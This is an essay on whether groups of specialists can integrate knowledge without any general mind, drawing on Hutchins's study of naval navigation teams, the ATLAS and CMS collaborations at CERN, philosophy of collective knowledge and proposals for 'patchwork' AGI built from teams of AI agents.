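# Can organized specialists do the work of a general mind? Evidence from science, large engineering programmes and teams of AI agents

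## What would it mean to integrate knowledge without a single general mind?

Groups now do much of the most demanding work in science and engineering, and no one member could know everything their results depend on. *The Collaboration*, an archived web page of the ATLAS particle-detector experiment at CERN, the European physics laboratory, reports about 3,000 scientific authors from 181 institutions, excluding most of the engineers and technicians. Producing a reference genome requires biologists, chemists, instrument makers and programmers. A spacecraft requires specialists in propellant valves, orbits, radio links and the behaviour of insulation in a vacuum, and few of them understand two of these subjects well.

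Some people who favour bounded AI tools, meaning systems that do a limited task with limited resources and without open-ended goals, cite such collectives as evidence that organized specialists can achieve very broad capability without a general mind anywhere in the arrangement. Critics answer that every member of a scientific collaboration is a human being, and therefore a general mind. Much then depends on what combines the specialists' contributions, and on whether anything less than a human could do that job.

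An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that it does so with little or no human oversight. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set a slightly lower threshold for AGI, the level of the median human on most such tasks. They define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Both sides of the debate therefore accept that an organized group can do far more than one person, but they disagree about what kind of members the group needs.

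### Fitting together and adding up

A joiner, a plumber and an electrician refit a kitchen, each on a different day. The joiner leaves a gap for the dishwasher, to the depth on the manufacturer's data sheet. The plumber runs the waste pipe along the wall behind the gap, at the correct slope. The electrician fixes a socket to the same stretch of wall, at a permitted height. Each job would pass inspection on its own. But the pipe and the plug keep the dishwasher from sliding all the way in, so it sticks out five centimetres too far and the drawer round the corner no longer opens. The problem remains until someone or something detects the clash and one of the three jobs is changed.

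Integration here means combining the work of separate parts into one coherent result. This includes noticing and repairing what does not fit, which is the hard part. *Prospering in Dynamically-Competitive Environments*, a management research paper, calls the integration of individuals' specialized knowledge the essence of what an organization can do.

Plenty of impressive group work involves very little integration of knowledge. The philosopher of science Giere, in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, mentions the SETI at Home project as a case of distributed computing. A million and a half volunteers lent spare time on their computers to search radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. Each computer worked through its own stretch of data, a fault in one stretch did not affect the others, and the project's output was close to a list of what the machines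 found. Giere makes a related distinction between pooling what several people know and a process in which an organized system acquires the pieces and coordinates them as it goes. Understanding a system of the second kind requires knowing how its components are organized as well as what they are.

*The subject of knowledge in collaborative science* (Uygun Tunç, 2023) discusses a case, invented by the philosopher Alexander Bird, that is hard to place on either side of this line. A physicist and a mathematician work separately and never interact. One establishes that if p is true then q is true, and the other establishes p. An assistant, by prior arrangement, publishes q. Uygun Tunç doubts that the two form a team, since nothing in the story would change if both were dead. Still, q is a single new result that neither of them had, so this is more than a list. The integration seems to have happened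 early, when whoever made the arrangement saw that the two results would together establish q. The inference also holds only if both researchers mean the same thing by p. Suppose the measurement is good only at low temperatures, but the proof needs p at every temperature. Then q does not follow, and an assistant who merely carries out the arrangement publishes it anyway.

Orestis Palermos, whose account Uygun Tunç also describes, sets a stricter condition for a distributed cognitive system. Its members must interact continuously and reciprocally, and this interaction must give the whole properties that are more than the sum of its parts. This is too strict as a definition of integration because it assumes that the members must keep communicating, when a good enough standard might let them work separately for years.

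Complementary skills do not amount to integration either. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical model of firms, keep the two apart in their arithmetic. In their toy economy a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. If a firm's members average *x* at coding and *y* at writing, its competence is the harmonic mean of the two:

competence = 2 / (1/*x* + 1/*y*)

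This formula gives more weight to the weaker skill, so either specialist alone has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill and has a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain "mosaic intelligence". Output per worker also depends on a separate number, coordination. When coordination is below 1, output per worker rises as the firm grows, peaks and then falls. At the value they give to coders and writers, 3/4, the peak comes at six people. In their example of a team that builds and documents a piece of software, two people working side by side can keep the whole design in mind and settle mismatches at once, but when twenty people work in subteams, meaning is lost in the handoffs.

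The increase from 1.8 to 5 assumes that the code and the manual describe the same product. The model can represent a mismatch between them only through the coordination number, which is a starting assumption for each type of worker. That is reasonable in an economic model, but answering the question about general minds requires explaining what determines that number.

### Three claims that often run together

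A person who calls a collaboration a mind without a thinker may have any of these in view:

- (a) No one knows the whole.
- (b) No one directs the whole.
- (c) No part is generally intelligent.

Claim (a) is the easiest to support. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) discusses a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. No one person could have done the experiment, he points out, and many of the authors would not even know how a given number in the paper was obtained. A few people drafted it, but Hardwig warns against thinking of them as masterminds who understood the entire procedure.

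Claim (b) is separate. A building contractor can direct a kitchen refit without knowing how to wire a socket, so someone can direct the whole even when no one knows all of it. But nobody directs a financial market. Traders act on their own information and incentives, and prices combine the effects of their trades.

Suppose the contractor leaves and the three trades work alone. None of them could do the others' jobs, so (a) holds. Nobody gives orders across the trades, so (b) holds too. But (c) is false, because all three workers can reason outside their own trade. A plumber who finds a socket in the way, for example, can work out what it is for, phone the electrician, follow an explanation from an unfamiliar trade and agree to move the pipe.

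It is also false of the physics experiment and the market. Giere is willing to speak of cognition where there are no minds, but he accepts that every existing cognitive system includes a human, and so a mind. If general intelligence is present in every case, no number of cases can show directly whether the result would hold without it. Human collectives can therefore establish (a) and (b), sometimes beyond reasonable doubt, but they offer at best indirect evidence on (c). One can look at how each misfit was discovered and ask whether a person's general understanding caught it, or whether a gauge, a form or a rule would have caught it without them.

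Writers on AI assert stronger and weaker versions of (c), which are easy to confuse. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that general capability may first appear in groups of agents that each fall short of AGI. They call this "patchwork AGI" and compare it to a research institution that handles problems no polymath could. Their proposal does not require (b), because although the group may have an orchestrator that divides the task, assigns the pieces and combines the results, it could conceivably do without one. They concede that human participation arguably makes the idea trivial, but reply that a collective that sets its own objectives and gives human experts only narrow tasks would still qualify in a weaker sense.

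*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) takes (c) further. It describes AGI as an archipelago of expert modules, each excellent in its own domain through exhaustive pattern recognition. It holds that their collective capability could be substantial even if no module and no organizing principle showed flexible, analogy-making general intelligence.

An agent can fall short of AGI and still be far from narrow. It might lose track of long tasks, or be poor at a handful of skills, yet still be able to read the electrician's note and see why the pipe has to move. A patchwork of such agents would contain no AGI, but many of its members would be generally capable, meaning able to understand and learn tasks well outside their own. Its success would be little evidence about whether a system built only from narrow parts could work.

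### Narrow components and bounded roles

A narrow component can do only its assigned kind of task and cannot reinterpret it. Bengio and colleagues' examples of narrow AI include programs that rank search results or play chess. A bounded role is a limited assignment, though the person or system that fills it may have wider abilities.

A camera that counts cars on a bridge will keep counting if the bridge begins to sag, whereas a student hired to do the same job would call someone. On ordinary days, both produce the same counts. The difference shows only when the assigned task is no longer the right one, so a job title or a long run of normal operation is poor evidence of whether a specialist would act like the camera or the student.

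Descriptions of AI teams contain the same ambiguity. Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the patchwork with a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, sends agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trend, and agent A writes the report. They observe that the group can do financial analysis although no single agent in it can. But if the company's financial year ends in June and the market figures run from January to December, agents B, C and D can each do their part correctly and the trend will still be off by six months. If agent C is a fixed extraction program, it passes the number on. If it is a broad language model instructed to act as a document parser, it may well mention the mismatch, and part of the integration then comes from an ability outside its assigned role. *Reframing Superintelligence*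 (Drexler, 2019) describes general intelligence as a system of AI services with bounded tasks, but explicitly allows those services broad knowledge of the world. This makes the proposal more plausible but less clearly a case of (c).

### What might do the integrating

There are at least four candidates, and the kitchen has room for all of them.

One candidate is a designed interface, an agreed form in which one part hands its work to another. If the data sheet had reserved a space behind the machine for pipes and required the socket to go inside the next cupboard, the three trades would not have needed to meet. This is the most promising option for anyone building with narrow components. But whoever wrote the sheet would have had to understand all three jobs, and the sheet would cover only the clashes its writer foresaw. AI developers have begun to standardize how agents find and call on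 one another, and Tomašev and colleagues consider these protocols critical to enabling a patchwork AGI. However, a common message format alone would not have caught the June year-end.

Specialists can also combine their knowledge through a shared artefact. If each trade working on a kitchen marks what it has installed on one drawing taped to the wall, a clash appears as two shapes in the same place. Part of the work of combining their knowledge is then done on paper rather than in anyone's head, much as on the navy ship that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied, where the crew plotted bearings from separate lookouts on a single chart. Somebody must still recognise that overlapping shapes are a problem, although a fairly simple program can do that for pipes and sockets.

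Selection and feedback need even less understanding. A firm that builds two hundred identical houses can try several kitchen layouts and drop those that bring complaints, without learning about the plug. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) suggests a similar process for AI, in which groups of agents publish finished results to a shared database and an independent group, which doesn't know how the first one worked, reviews them or tries to replicate them. The method needs a clear signal of failure and repeated attempts, and a spacecraft that flies once allows few attempts.

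People who understand several parts can also integrate knowledge. A joiner who has fitted many dishwashers, for example, knows to ask where the plug will go before anyone starts drilling. This is overlapping knowledge, which means knowledge of a task held by members other than the one assigned to it. It differs from skill at getting people to work together. Imas and colleagues assume in their model that coordinators have the lowest possible score, 1, in both coding and writing but can still increase the firm's optimal size, so a good integrator in that model need not understand the parts. Whether this is true of real integrators is an empirical question. If most integration in science depends on people with overlapping knowledge, then science is evidence against building systems from narrow specialists alone.

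In practice the four depend on each other. A person who knew the trades wrote the data sheet, and somebody decided which complaints would count. To credit one of the four, we have to find something that did not fit and that nobody had planned for, and see which of them caught it. Finding that a collective had good standards or clever generalists is not enough.

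## How can a ship's crew compute what no member computes?

In the early 1980s, Edwin Hutchins was studying the navigation crew of a US Navy helicopter carrier when an engineering breakdown knocked out the ship's gyrocompass as it entered harbour. Nobody had planned for this, and the crew had to find another way to work out where they were.

Hutchins, an experienced ocean navigator, went to sea with several crews to see how they did this work. His book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) became the founding text of distributed cognition, the study of thinking as a process spread across several people and their instruments, records and procedures. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh count a thing as part of a cognitive process because of its function in that process, wherever it is located. A researcher can therefore study a whole ship's bridge as a single unit.

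### From a landmark to a pencil line

For most of a voyage, one sailor navigates alone. Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that near a port the work can exceed what any individual can do, and a team takes over. On the carrier, up to ten people took part in a cycle that they usually repeated every three minutes. In *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of the book, Keller and Bazerman (1996) describe who did what.

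An observer with a telescopic sight stands on each side of the ship. At an agreed moment, the observers point their sights at three landmarks the navigators have chosen. A scale in the sight, which takes its zero from the gyrocompass, shows each landmark's bearing, its direction in degrees clockwise from true north. The observer reads the three-digit bearing into the intercom, and a recorder on the bridge writes it in a log and repeats it aloud. The plotter then sets the bearing on the hoey, a protractor with a long straight arm, and lays it on the chart so that the arm passes through the landmark's symbol. The ship must be somewhere along that arm, so the plotter draws a pencil line along it near the ship's expected position.

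By then a direction in the harbour has become, in turn, a scale reading, a spoken number, a log entry, a tool setting and a line. Hutchins calls this the propagation of representational state. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who also wrote for Keller and Bazerman's symposium, considers this the book's central idea and stresses that each change of medium changes the skill a person needs.

In a simple example, landmark A is at (0,0) and landmark B is at (4,0), in nautical miles with north up. The observers report A at 315 degrees, which is north-west, and B at 045, which is north-east. The ship is therefore south-east of A, on the line *y* = −*x*, and south-west of B, on the line *y* = *x* − 4. Solving the two equations gives *x* = 2 and *y* = −2. The plotter finds the same position without solving them, by drawing the two lines in pencil and seeing where they cross. On Hutchins's account,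 the tools give the user a different problem that calls for different abilities, rather than amplifying anyone's abilities.

Hutchins makes a similar point in *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight* (2010) with the three-minute rule for speed. A navigator takes the number of yards the ship travels in three minutes and drops the last two digits to get its speed in knots, so 1,500 yards means 15 knots. The rule works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, and nobody has to multiply or divide.

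Two lines that are not parallel always cross, even when one of them is wrong. Suppose an observer misreads the bearing of B as 055. The lines now cross about half a nautical mile from the ship, and nothing on the chart reveals the error. Navigators therefore usually take a third bearing. Suppose landmark C is at (2,2), due north of the ship, so that its line is *x* = 2. With correct bearings, all three lines meet at a point, but with the misread one they form a triangle with sides of 0.4 to 0.6 nautical miles. Real bearings nearly always leave a small triangle, and Hutchins remarks in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* that the navigator's anxiety is roughly proportional to its size.

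Choosing the landmarks takes more judgement than drawing the lines. The navigators must estimate where the ship will be at the next fix and find three landmarks whose lines will cross there at steep angles. The lines from A and B cross at a right angle, so a one-degree error in the line from B moves the fix by about 90 metres. If they crossed at ten degrees, the same error would move it by more than 500 metres.

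No one on the bridge follows all of this at once. Seifert and Hutchins describe the observers as "meter readers", who can report a string of digits without thinking about the direction it stands for. But an experienced sailor knows every step of a position fix and performs all of them alone on the open sea, so the crew differs a good deal from Hardwig's 99 physicists. The team divides the work because one person could not finish it in three minutes, and only this time limit puts the fix beyond any single member.

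### When the gyrocompass failed

Without the gyrocompass the sights no longer showed true bearings. The observers could still measure a relative bearing, the angle from the ship's bow round to the landmark. To turn that into a true bearing the crew had to know where the bow was pointing, and for this they had a magnetic compass, which needs two corrections. Deviation is the error that the ship's own magnetism causes, and it changes with the heading. Variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north, and it depends on where the ship is. So:

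true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

Westerly corrections count as negative. Suppose the compass reads 022, with a deviation of 5 degrees west and a variation of 13 degrees east, and the observers report relative bearings of 285, 015 and 330:

- A: 022 − 5 + 13 + 285 = 315
- B: 022 − 5 + 13 + 015 = 045
- C: 022 − 5 + 13 + 330 = 360, which is the same as 000

Each line takes three additions (counting the subtraction as one), so the three-line fix takes nine. But the first three terms are the same for every line, and their sum, 030, is the ship's true heading. Computing it once takes two additions, and each landmark then takes one more, for a total of five. This works only if one heading applies to all three sightings, so on a turning ship the observers have to take them at almost the same moment.

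Four numbers can be grouped in fifteen ways for adding two at a time. If the crew reuses every subtotal it can, a fix takes five additions with three of these groupings, seven with another six and nine with the remaining six. The crew can also divide the additions in any grouping among its members in several ways.

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a "rather chaotic" search through ways of calculating and ways of dividing the work, which ended in a new and stable arrangement. No designer produced this arrangement, and Hutchins argues that the crew did not really design it either, though in retrospect it looked like the sort of solution one would hope for from a designer. He attributes some aspects of the response to conscious reflection, and others, particularly the division of cognitive labour, to individuals adapting without reflection to what each saw as the demands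 of their immediate task. He concludes that the organization discovered the arrangement before any of its members did, though they may have understood it afterwards.

### Did the organization find it first?

In a hypothetical case, one sailor reads the magnetic compass and another takes the calls from the observers. The heading is available immediately, while the relative bearings arrive later and all together. To get something done while waiting, the first sailor corrects the heading and calls out 030. The second then adds that number to each of the three bearings. This reduces the work from nine additions to five, without either sailor comparing the totals. The change could also come in stages, from nine additions to seven and then to five, because each saving makes somebody's job a little easier.

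"Discovered" is still a strong word for this. Recordings of a crew can show that its members worked in a new way before anyone described it, but they can hardly show that nobody had seen the point of it, since a busy sailor who spots a shortcut may take it without comment. The useful subtotal, the true heading, was not new either. Correcting a compass heading for deviation and variation is standard practice, and sailors who have learned it already think of the true heading as a quantity in its own right. They lacked a settled understanding of who should produce it and when, and Hutchins also argues his claim most strongly for this division of labour. A narrower version seems quite believable: the crew was using an efficient division of labour before anyone could have described it.

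Some reviewers doubted that any of this amounts to thinking by a group. Shalizi, in *Naval Collective Intelligence*, objects that every representation in the book belongs to some individual. The chart, for instance, is an external aid for the quartermaster in charge, and Shalizi sees no reason to call it an internal representation of the ship's. In clear cases of emergent computation one has to assume representations that no single component holds, as no single neuron holds an idea. (Giere, who draws on Hutchins for his account of physics, prefers the more cautious of two definitions of distributed cognition, as Brown, in *Science as socially distributed cognition*, notes.)

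Button (1997), in *Book Review*, admires the ethnography but thinks a reader could remove the cognitive theory without weakening the account of what the navigators do. That seems right for the routine fix, where little is left to explain once we know that the observer reported 315 and the plotter drew the line. The computational description is more useful for the breakdown, because the difference between nine additions and five depends on how the work is arranged, whoever fills the posts, though that difference doesn't require a collective mind.

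Latour leaves even less to the individual than Hutchins does. He thinks that once part of the cognition is attributed to the instruments, procedures and ranks, only a "very lightly equipped" human being remains to coordinate them. This reading would help someone who wants to build with narrow components, since a program might be able to replace such a person. But Latour is dissatisfied with how Hutchins describes the coordinating, and finds his metaphors for the people, "glue" and a "malleable and adaptable coordinating tissue", weak. The metaphors also weaken the case for narrow components, which are not malleable or adaptable. The sailors who made the local adjustments could see that the old job no longer made sense, take an unfamiliar number from a shipmate and change what they did with it. The case is decent evidence that no one has to direct the whole, but not that the members could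 be narrow.

### Sailors who have done each other's jobs

Hutchins's fieldwork also provides the best evidence for what those general abilities contribute. Seifert and Hutchins found that the navigation teams they watched made errors at a surprisingly high rate, but team members caught and corrected virtually all of them. To catch an error, a person needs access to it, some idea of what should have happened and attention to spare. Errors are also easier to catch because people in different posts look at the same number in different ways.

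Crew members gain much of the knowledge as they climb the career ladder. Novices start by gathering readings and later process them, so they move through the posts in the same order as the data. Whoever receives a bearing has taken bearings before and knows how they go wrong. This overlapping knowledge requires extra training, and Seifert and Hutchins see no sign that anyone planned it. Seniors can also complete the tasks of the people below them, according to the University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*. In an earlier chapter, summarized in AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, Hutchins argued that this spread of knowledge makes the team very robust "in the face of individual component failure".

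In one exchange that Seifert and Hutchins report, the ship lay due west of the harbour at noon, and someone asked a novice how far west it could go and still be back by 1600. He measured an hour's run and marked it off four times westward from the harbour. A more experienced quartermaster watching him objected that the ship would not keep going west to that point if it had to be back by 1600. If the ship makes 10 knots and is already 10 miles out at noon, it would reach the novice's mark, 40 miles from the harbour, at 1500 and get home at 1900. The right method is to subtract the one-hour trip home from the four hours available and halve the remainder, so the ship turns at 1330, 25 miles out. The novice had used the dividers correctly and nothing on the chart showed the mistake, but the quartermaster caught it because he understood the question.

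When a bearing is misread, geometry alone enlarges the triangle formed by the three lines, and a simple program could measure it. Working out which line is wrong, and why, takes more. Some mistakes, however, don't enlarge the triangle. Suppose that someone in the crew without a gyrocompass adds the 5 degrees of westerly deviation instead of subtracting them. The subtotal comes to 040, and because the crew reuses it for every bearing to save four additions, all three bearings are ten degrees too high. Landmarks A, B and C happen to lie on one circle with the ship, so the three wrong lines still meet at a single point, about 0.7 nautical miles from the true one, and the chart shows no sign of the mistake.

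More structure could cover part of this gap. One team member measures the depth of the water at each fix, and that depth may not match the charted depth at the false position. In an anonymous forum post, *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a mariner recalls that a second team on Navy ships plotted the position by radar at the same time. The post is thin evidence, but the practice makes sense because radar fixes based on distances alone would not share the compass error. Otherwise, somebody has to sense that the ship is not at its plotted position, and Keller and Bazerman report that experienced navigators do develop a feel for such errors.

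Capable people do not always use what they know. The observers understand what a bearing is for, but they often let through implausible readings that they could have caught by thinking of them as directions. Seifert and Hutchins suggest a gyrocompass display that shows the observers the full circle of directions instead of a small part of it. But they note that an observer who knows what the reading should be may begin to see it on the scale, and so lose the independence of someone who merely reads the scale.

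Some ships assign an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculation and only watches for mistakes. This leaves the team with less capacity to calculate, and the evaluator may catch an error later than someone doing the work would. Under a heavy workload, people make more errors and have less attention left for noticing other people's.

### What the structure leaves to people

For a routine fix, the structure of the system integrates most of the crew's work. The interfaces are so well defined that an observer can do the job while thinking about something else, and instruments have since taken over more of the integration. *Compasses*, a chapter of a navigation manual, describes magnetic flux gate compasses that correct for deviation and variation automatically, so the crew no longer has to calculate the true heading. But people who understood navigation built this structure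 over centuries. Latour adds that the structure includes the landmarks, because the engineers and cartographers who made the charts also put up the landmarks.

During the breakdown, the crew relied on both the team's structure and its members' overlapping knowledge. Sailors who knew something of each other's work improvised procedures, and Keller and Bazerman note that these quickly settled into new routines. Hutchins's case cannot show how much the structure and the shared knowledge each contributed, because the senior sailors had their wider knowledge throughout. Separating the two would take an experiment that restricts what participants know or may tell each other.

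Crews still turn to people when equipment fails. *Batten the Hatches* (2026), a cybersecurity study, found that ten of 16 military mariners would add technical experts or more navigators to the navigation team. The mariners' backups often relied on traditional navigation, and several thought that dependence on electronics had weakened those skills. The career ladder that Seifert and Hutchins describe suggests one reason. When an instrument takes the bearings, junior sailors no longer learn to recognise a bad bearing as they move up.

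## Who knows the result of an experiment with thousands of authors?

A senior quartermaster on Hutchins's ship could have fixed its position alone, given enough time, but no physicist could have discovered the Higgs boson alone. The particle is evidence for a field that, in the standard theory, allows elementary particles to have mass. Two collaborations at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, announced its discovery in 2012. Each had built its own detector on the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre underground ring where proton beams collide. CMS is about as large as ATLAS, with more than 3,000 physicists, according to Junk and Lyons (2020) in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*.

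### From a collision to a paper

The ATLAS detector weighs about 7,000 tons and has roughly 100 million readout channels. Different groups designed and built its layers. At the centre, a pixel detector and a tracker record the paths of charged particles. Around these, calorimeters absorb most particles and measure their energy. The outermost layer detects muons, heavier relatives of the electron that pass through the inner layers.

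A Higgs boson decays before it has travelled a measurable distance, so physicists have to infer it from what it leaves behind. Sometimes it leaves two photons. If their energies are *E*₁ and *E*₂ and the angle between their paths is θ, the particle that produced them had the mass

*m* = √(2*E*₁*E*₂(1 − cos θ))

Energy and mass are both measured in GeV here, and a proton has a mass of about 1 GeV. Two photons of 62.5 GeV each that fly off in opposite directions (cos θ = −1) give a mass of 125 GeV. Many other processes also produce pairs of photons, so analysts can't draw a conclusion from a single pair. They calculate the mass for many pairs and look for a small bump at one value.

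They need numbers from people in other groups to interpret that bump. About a billion collisions happen every second, and the computers can record at most 1,000 of them. A set of algorithms called the trigger therefore keeps about one collision in a million and permanently discards the rest. Physicists must then estimate what share of the wanted collisions the trigger kept. When the analysts count 80 Higgs bosons, the true number is 100 if the trigger kept 80% of them, but about 89 if it kept 90%.

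Calibration specialists work out how much energy each calorimeter signal represents. If their scale reads 1% too high, both photon energies and the mass go up by 1%, and the bump appears at 126.25 GeV. It looks as sharp as before, so the people who plotted it may find nothing wrong. The calibrators can test for this error by checking their scale against the Z boson, whose mass earlier experiments measured very precisely. Other physicists simulate what the detector would record with and without a Higgs boson, so that the analysts can compare the data with both. By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery only if background processes alone would produce an excess that large less than once in about 3.5 million tries. This threshold guards against chance, but the calculated odds will be wrong if the simulated background is wrong.

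All of these people sign the paper, usually in alphabetical order. IUPAP (2008), the international union for physics, explains that they do so because experts in hardware, calibration and analysis are all essential to the result. It accepts that a publication list is therefore no longer a good way to judge what one physicist has achieved.

Any member of ATLAS can object to a paper before it goes to a journal. *A continuous integration and web framework* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure under a system that ATLAS launched in 2017, five years after the Higgs discovery. A team carries out the analysis, and an editorial board reviews the work and decides whether it is worth publishing. The draft goes to the whole collaboration for comments, which are discussed at an approval meeting, and then circulates a second time. The chair of the publication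 committee signs it off, and the collaboration's spokesperson gives it a final review before it goes to a journal. The same team and board handle the journal referees' questions. Software checks the formatting and compares the journal's list of authors with the collaboration's. People review the physics, though *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes a panel of AI agents that imitates this kind of review.

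The rival experiment, CMS, provides an outside check. Different people built it to a different design, so a bad cable or a calibration error in one detector is unlikely to recur in the other. In their 2012 discovery papers, ATLAS put the new particle's mass at 126.0 GeV and CMS at 125.3, each with an uncertainty of about 0.6. The gap of 0.7 is smaller than the combined uncertainty, √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85. The two detectors found a bump in nearly the same place, which was powerful evidence that the particle exists but a weak test of the calibration. A 1% error in one experiment's energies would have shifted its answer by 1.25 GeV, only about one and a half times the combined uncertainty, which is too little for anyone to be sure that something was wrong. The two collaborations also share a collider, a theory and some simulation software, and a mistake in any of these could mislead both.

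### Whether an experiment can know anything

Suppose a physicist who spent ten years on the muon chambers has read and signed the finished Higgs paper. The physicist can follow the argument but could not say whether the photon energies are right, and has no time to learn how to check them. Does the physicist know that the Higgs boson exists?

Hardwig calls the specialist's reliance on results one cannot check epistemic dependence, and considers it perfectly rational because the specialist has good reasons to think that the calibrators have good reasons. But then either the specialist knows that the particle exists without having most of the evidence, or the physicists know it only as a group. Hardwig finds the group option perhaps easier to accept, since it preserves the old idea that whoever knows something must have the evidence for it.

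The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina began observing physicists at CERN in 1987 and recorded their meetings for years. *How Superorganisms Change* reports that the physicists talked constantly, in meetings, in the cafeteria and while jogging through the vineyards, and that no central office gathered information and issued orders. Much of the talk consisted of status reports on what each group had done and how its equipment had performed. Knorr-Cetina calls the result an "uninterrupted hum of self-knowledge", from which anyone could work out what needed doing next.

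On this account, decisions tended to emerge from accumulated facts. In 1989 a physicist worried that the ageing computer that wrote the data to tape might not last through the next run, so he asked the manufacturer for figures on how such machines deteriorate. The figures could not settle how much downtime was acceptable, but he could use them to estimate how much data he would lose and to compare the cost of repairs with that of a new computer. With enough facts like these, one course might come to look obvious.

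Individual authorship mattered little. At a meeting of UA2, an earlier CERN experiment, someone passed round a list of everyone who had given a conference talk in the past four years, to help the group choose the next speakers. The person who presented a result need not have worked on it. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), Knorr-Cetina concludes that authority in such an experiment is spread out because expertise is. Giere (2002), in *Distributed Cognition in Epistemic Cultures*, summarizes her view that the leaders stand "in the middle" and coordinate more than they direct. The knower is then the experiment, meaning the people together with the detector. The muon specialist may speak for what the experiment knows without knowing it as an individual.

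These observations are good evidence about how physicists share credit and settle on a plan, but weaker evidence about who knows the result, because a speaker chosen from a list may understand it very well. What emerges is also not always based on the facts. Knorr-Cetina notes that a technology could come to look inferior because its supporters lacked the staff or money to run the simulations and build the prototypes.

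Giere accepts most of her description but rejects the idea of a new knower. Taking Hutchins's ship as a model, he imagines 100 people running the collider and the detector to collect data on the Higgs boson's mass. No number of people could do this without the machines, so he counts the people and machines together as a cognitive system that produces knowledge. But he sees no need to credit the system with knowledge, belief or consciousness. Physicists can say "this experiment has shown that" the particle exists, but on his account it has shown this to the physicists. No individual could have produced the result, but individuals can come to know it "in a completely ordinary sense", and Giere thinks the muon specialist does. In his view, no objective fact settles which way of talking is right, and the choice depends on which gives the best overall view of science.

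Can the two halves of this position stand together? Vaesen, in *Giere’s (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, argues that they cannot. His example is the Hubble Space Telescope, whose work he divides into four steps:

capture data → send it to Earth → make it readable → turn it into knowledge

In a genuine system, each part does something different from the whole, as no single part of a watch keeps time. But if only humans can know things, a human must carry out the last step, which is the same task that Giere gives to the whole. That leaves a telescope that produces data and a scientist who produces knowledge from it, which is the traditional picture that Giere set out to replace. Vaesen argues that the scientist's dependence on the telescope doesn't change this, because we also need the sun to see, and cognitive scientists don't usually count the sun as part of the system they study.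 On this analysis, Giere's muon specialist knows about the Higgs boson as any individual knows anything, by judging evidence, much of it from colleagues and machines. Vaesen accepts that Giere could avoid the problem by crediting instruments with knowledge or by weakening what "knowledge" means, but recommends the individual picture until someone shows that the distributed one explains more.

The objection works well for one astronomer with one image. It fits ATLAS less well, because there even the last step is divided among people. Judging whether the bump is a particle depends on the energy scale, the trigger and the simulated background, and different people can vouch for each. Vaesen allows in a footnote that a group of scientists might be the system that produces the knowledge. That would separate the detector from the physicists, but it wouldn't settle whether the group knows something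 that its members do not.

Alexander Bird, who invented the case of the physicist and the mathematician who never meet, thinks that a group can know a result. In another of his cases, a scientist publishes a discovery in a little-read journal. The scientist dies, and everyone who read the paper dies or forgets it. Years later a researcher finds it through an index and uses it. Bird holds that science knew the result all along, though for a time no living person did. He argues that a scientific community, like a mind, produces statements, has ways of filtering out false ones, and uses the rest in action and further inquiry. ATLAS easily meets these conditions, since its boards and circulations act as filters and other physicists build on its papers. Bird's account doesn't require a collective consciousness. He could say that the community knew of the Higgs boson whether or not the muon specialist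 ever read the paper, and that reading it gives the specialist a share in that knowledge.

A forgotten paper may be only a record from which somebody could acquire knowledge, rather than knowledge itself. Even on Bird's view, the paper counts as knowledge because a reader who can understand it can find and use it. So if his argument succeeds, it shows that a group can know what no member knows, but it does not settle what the members must be able to do.

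All these philosophers could agree that if the energy scale were wrong by 1%, the muon specialist would be unlikely to notice, but somebody who understood both the calorimeter and the photon analysis might. One can investigate how many such people a collaboration has, and where they come from, without first deciding who knows the result.

### How the designers of ATLAS learned one another's work

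*Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN* (Tuertscher, Garud and Kumaraswamy, 2014) investigates this question for the years in which ATLAS took shape. It draws on two decades of minutes, notes and e-mails, 108 interviews and 12 visits, most about a week long. The 175 institutes that built the detector had signed a memorandum that nobody could enforce. Each had one vote on the collaboration's board, whatever its size, and decisions needed a two-thirds majority. The spokesperson had no formal authority over the members, who answered to their home institutes.

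ATLAS began in 1992 as a merger of two groups that favoured different designs. The whole detector could not be tested before it was built, and no one knew enough to choose all its parts, so the collaboration set up a review panel for each main subsystem. Each panel included supporters of the competing designs and people working on other subsystems. One participant recalled that the two sides in the calorimeter panel asked each other "nasty questions in writing" and got the answers at the next meeting. A group had to study a rival's design closely to find its weak points. The documents went to everyone, and outsiders often joined in when a choice might affect their own equipment.

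Through this, people gained a working knowledge of some of their neighbours' subjects. Tuertscher and colleagues call the overall pattern interlaced knowledge, meaning knowledge that overlaps in many small pockets. A calorimeter physicist understands part of the inner detector, an inner-detector engineer understands part of the magnet, and nobody understands all three in depth.

A dispute in 1997 shows how these pockets helped. The inner detector packs a lot of electronics into a small space. Its engineers, who had concentrated on cooling, wanted to use binary ice, a slurry of ice and liquid that carries heat away very well. Scientists from other subsystems, who by then knew something about the inner detector, pointed out that this coolant could damage their own equipment. A task force examined the risks, including water leaks, and proposed evaporative cooling instead, which also needed less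 material.

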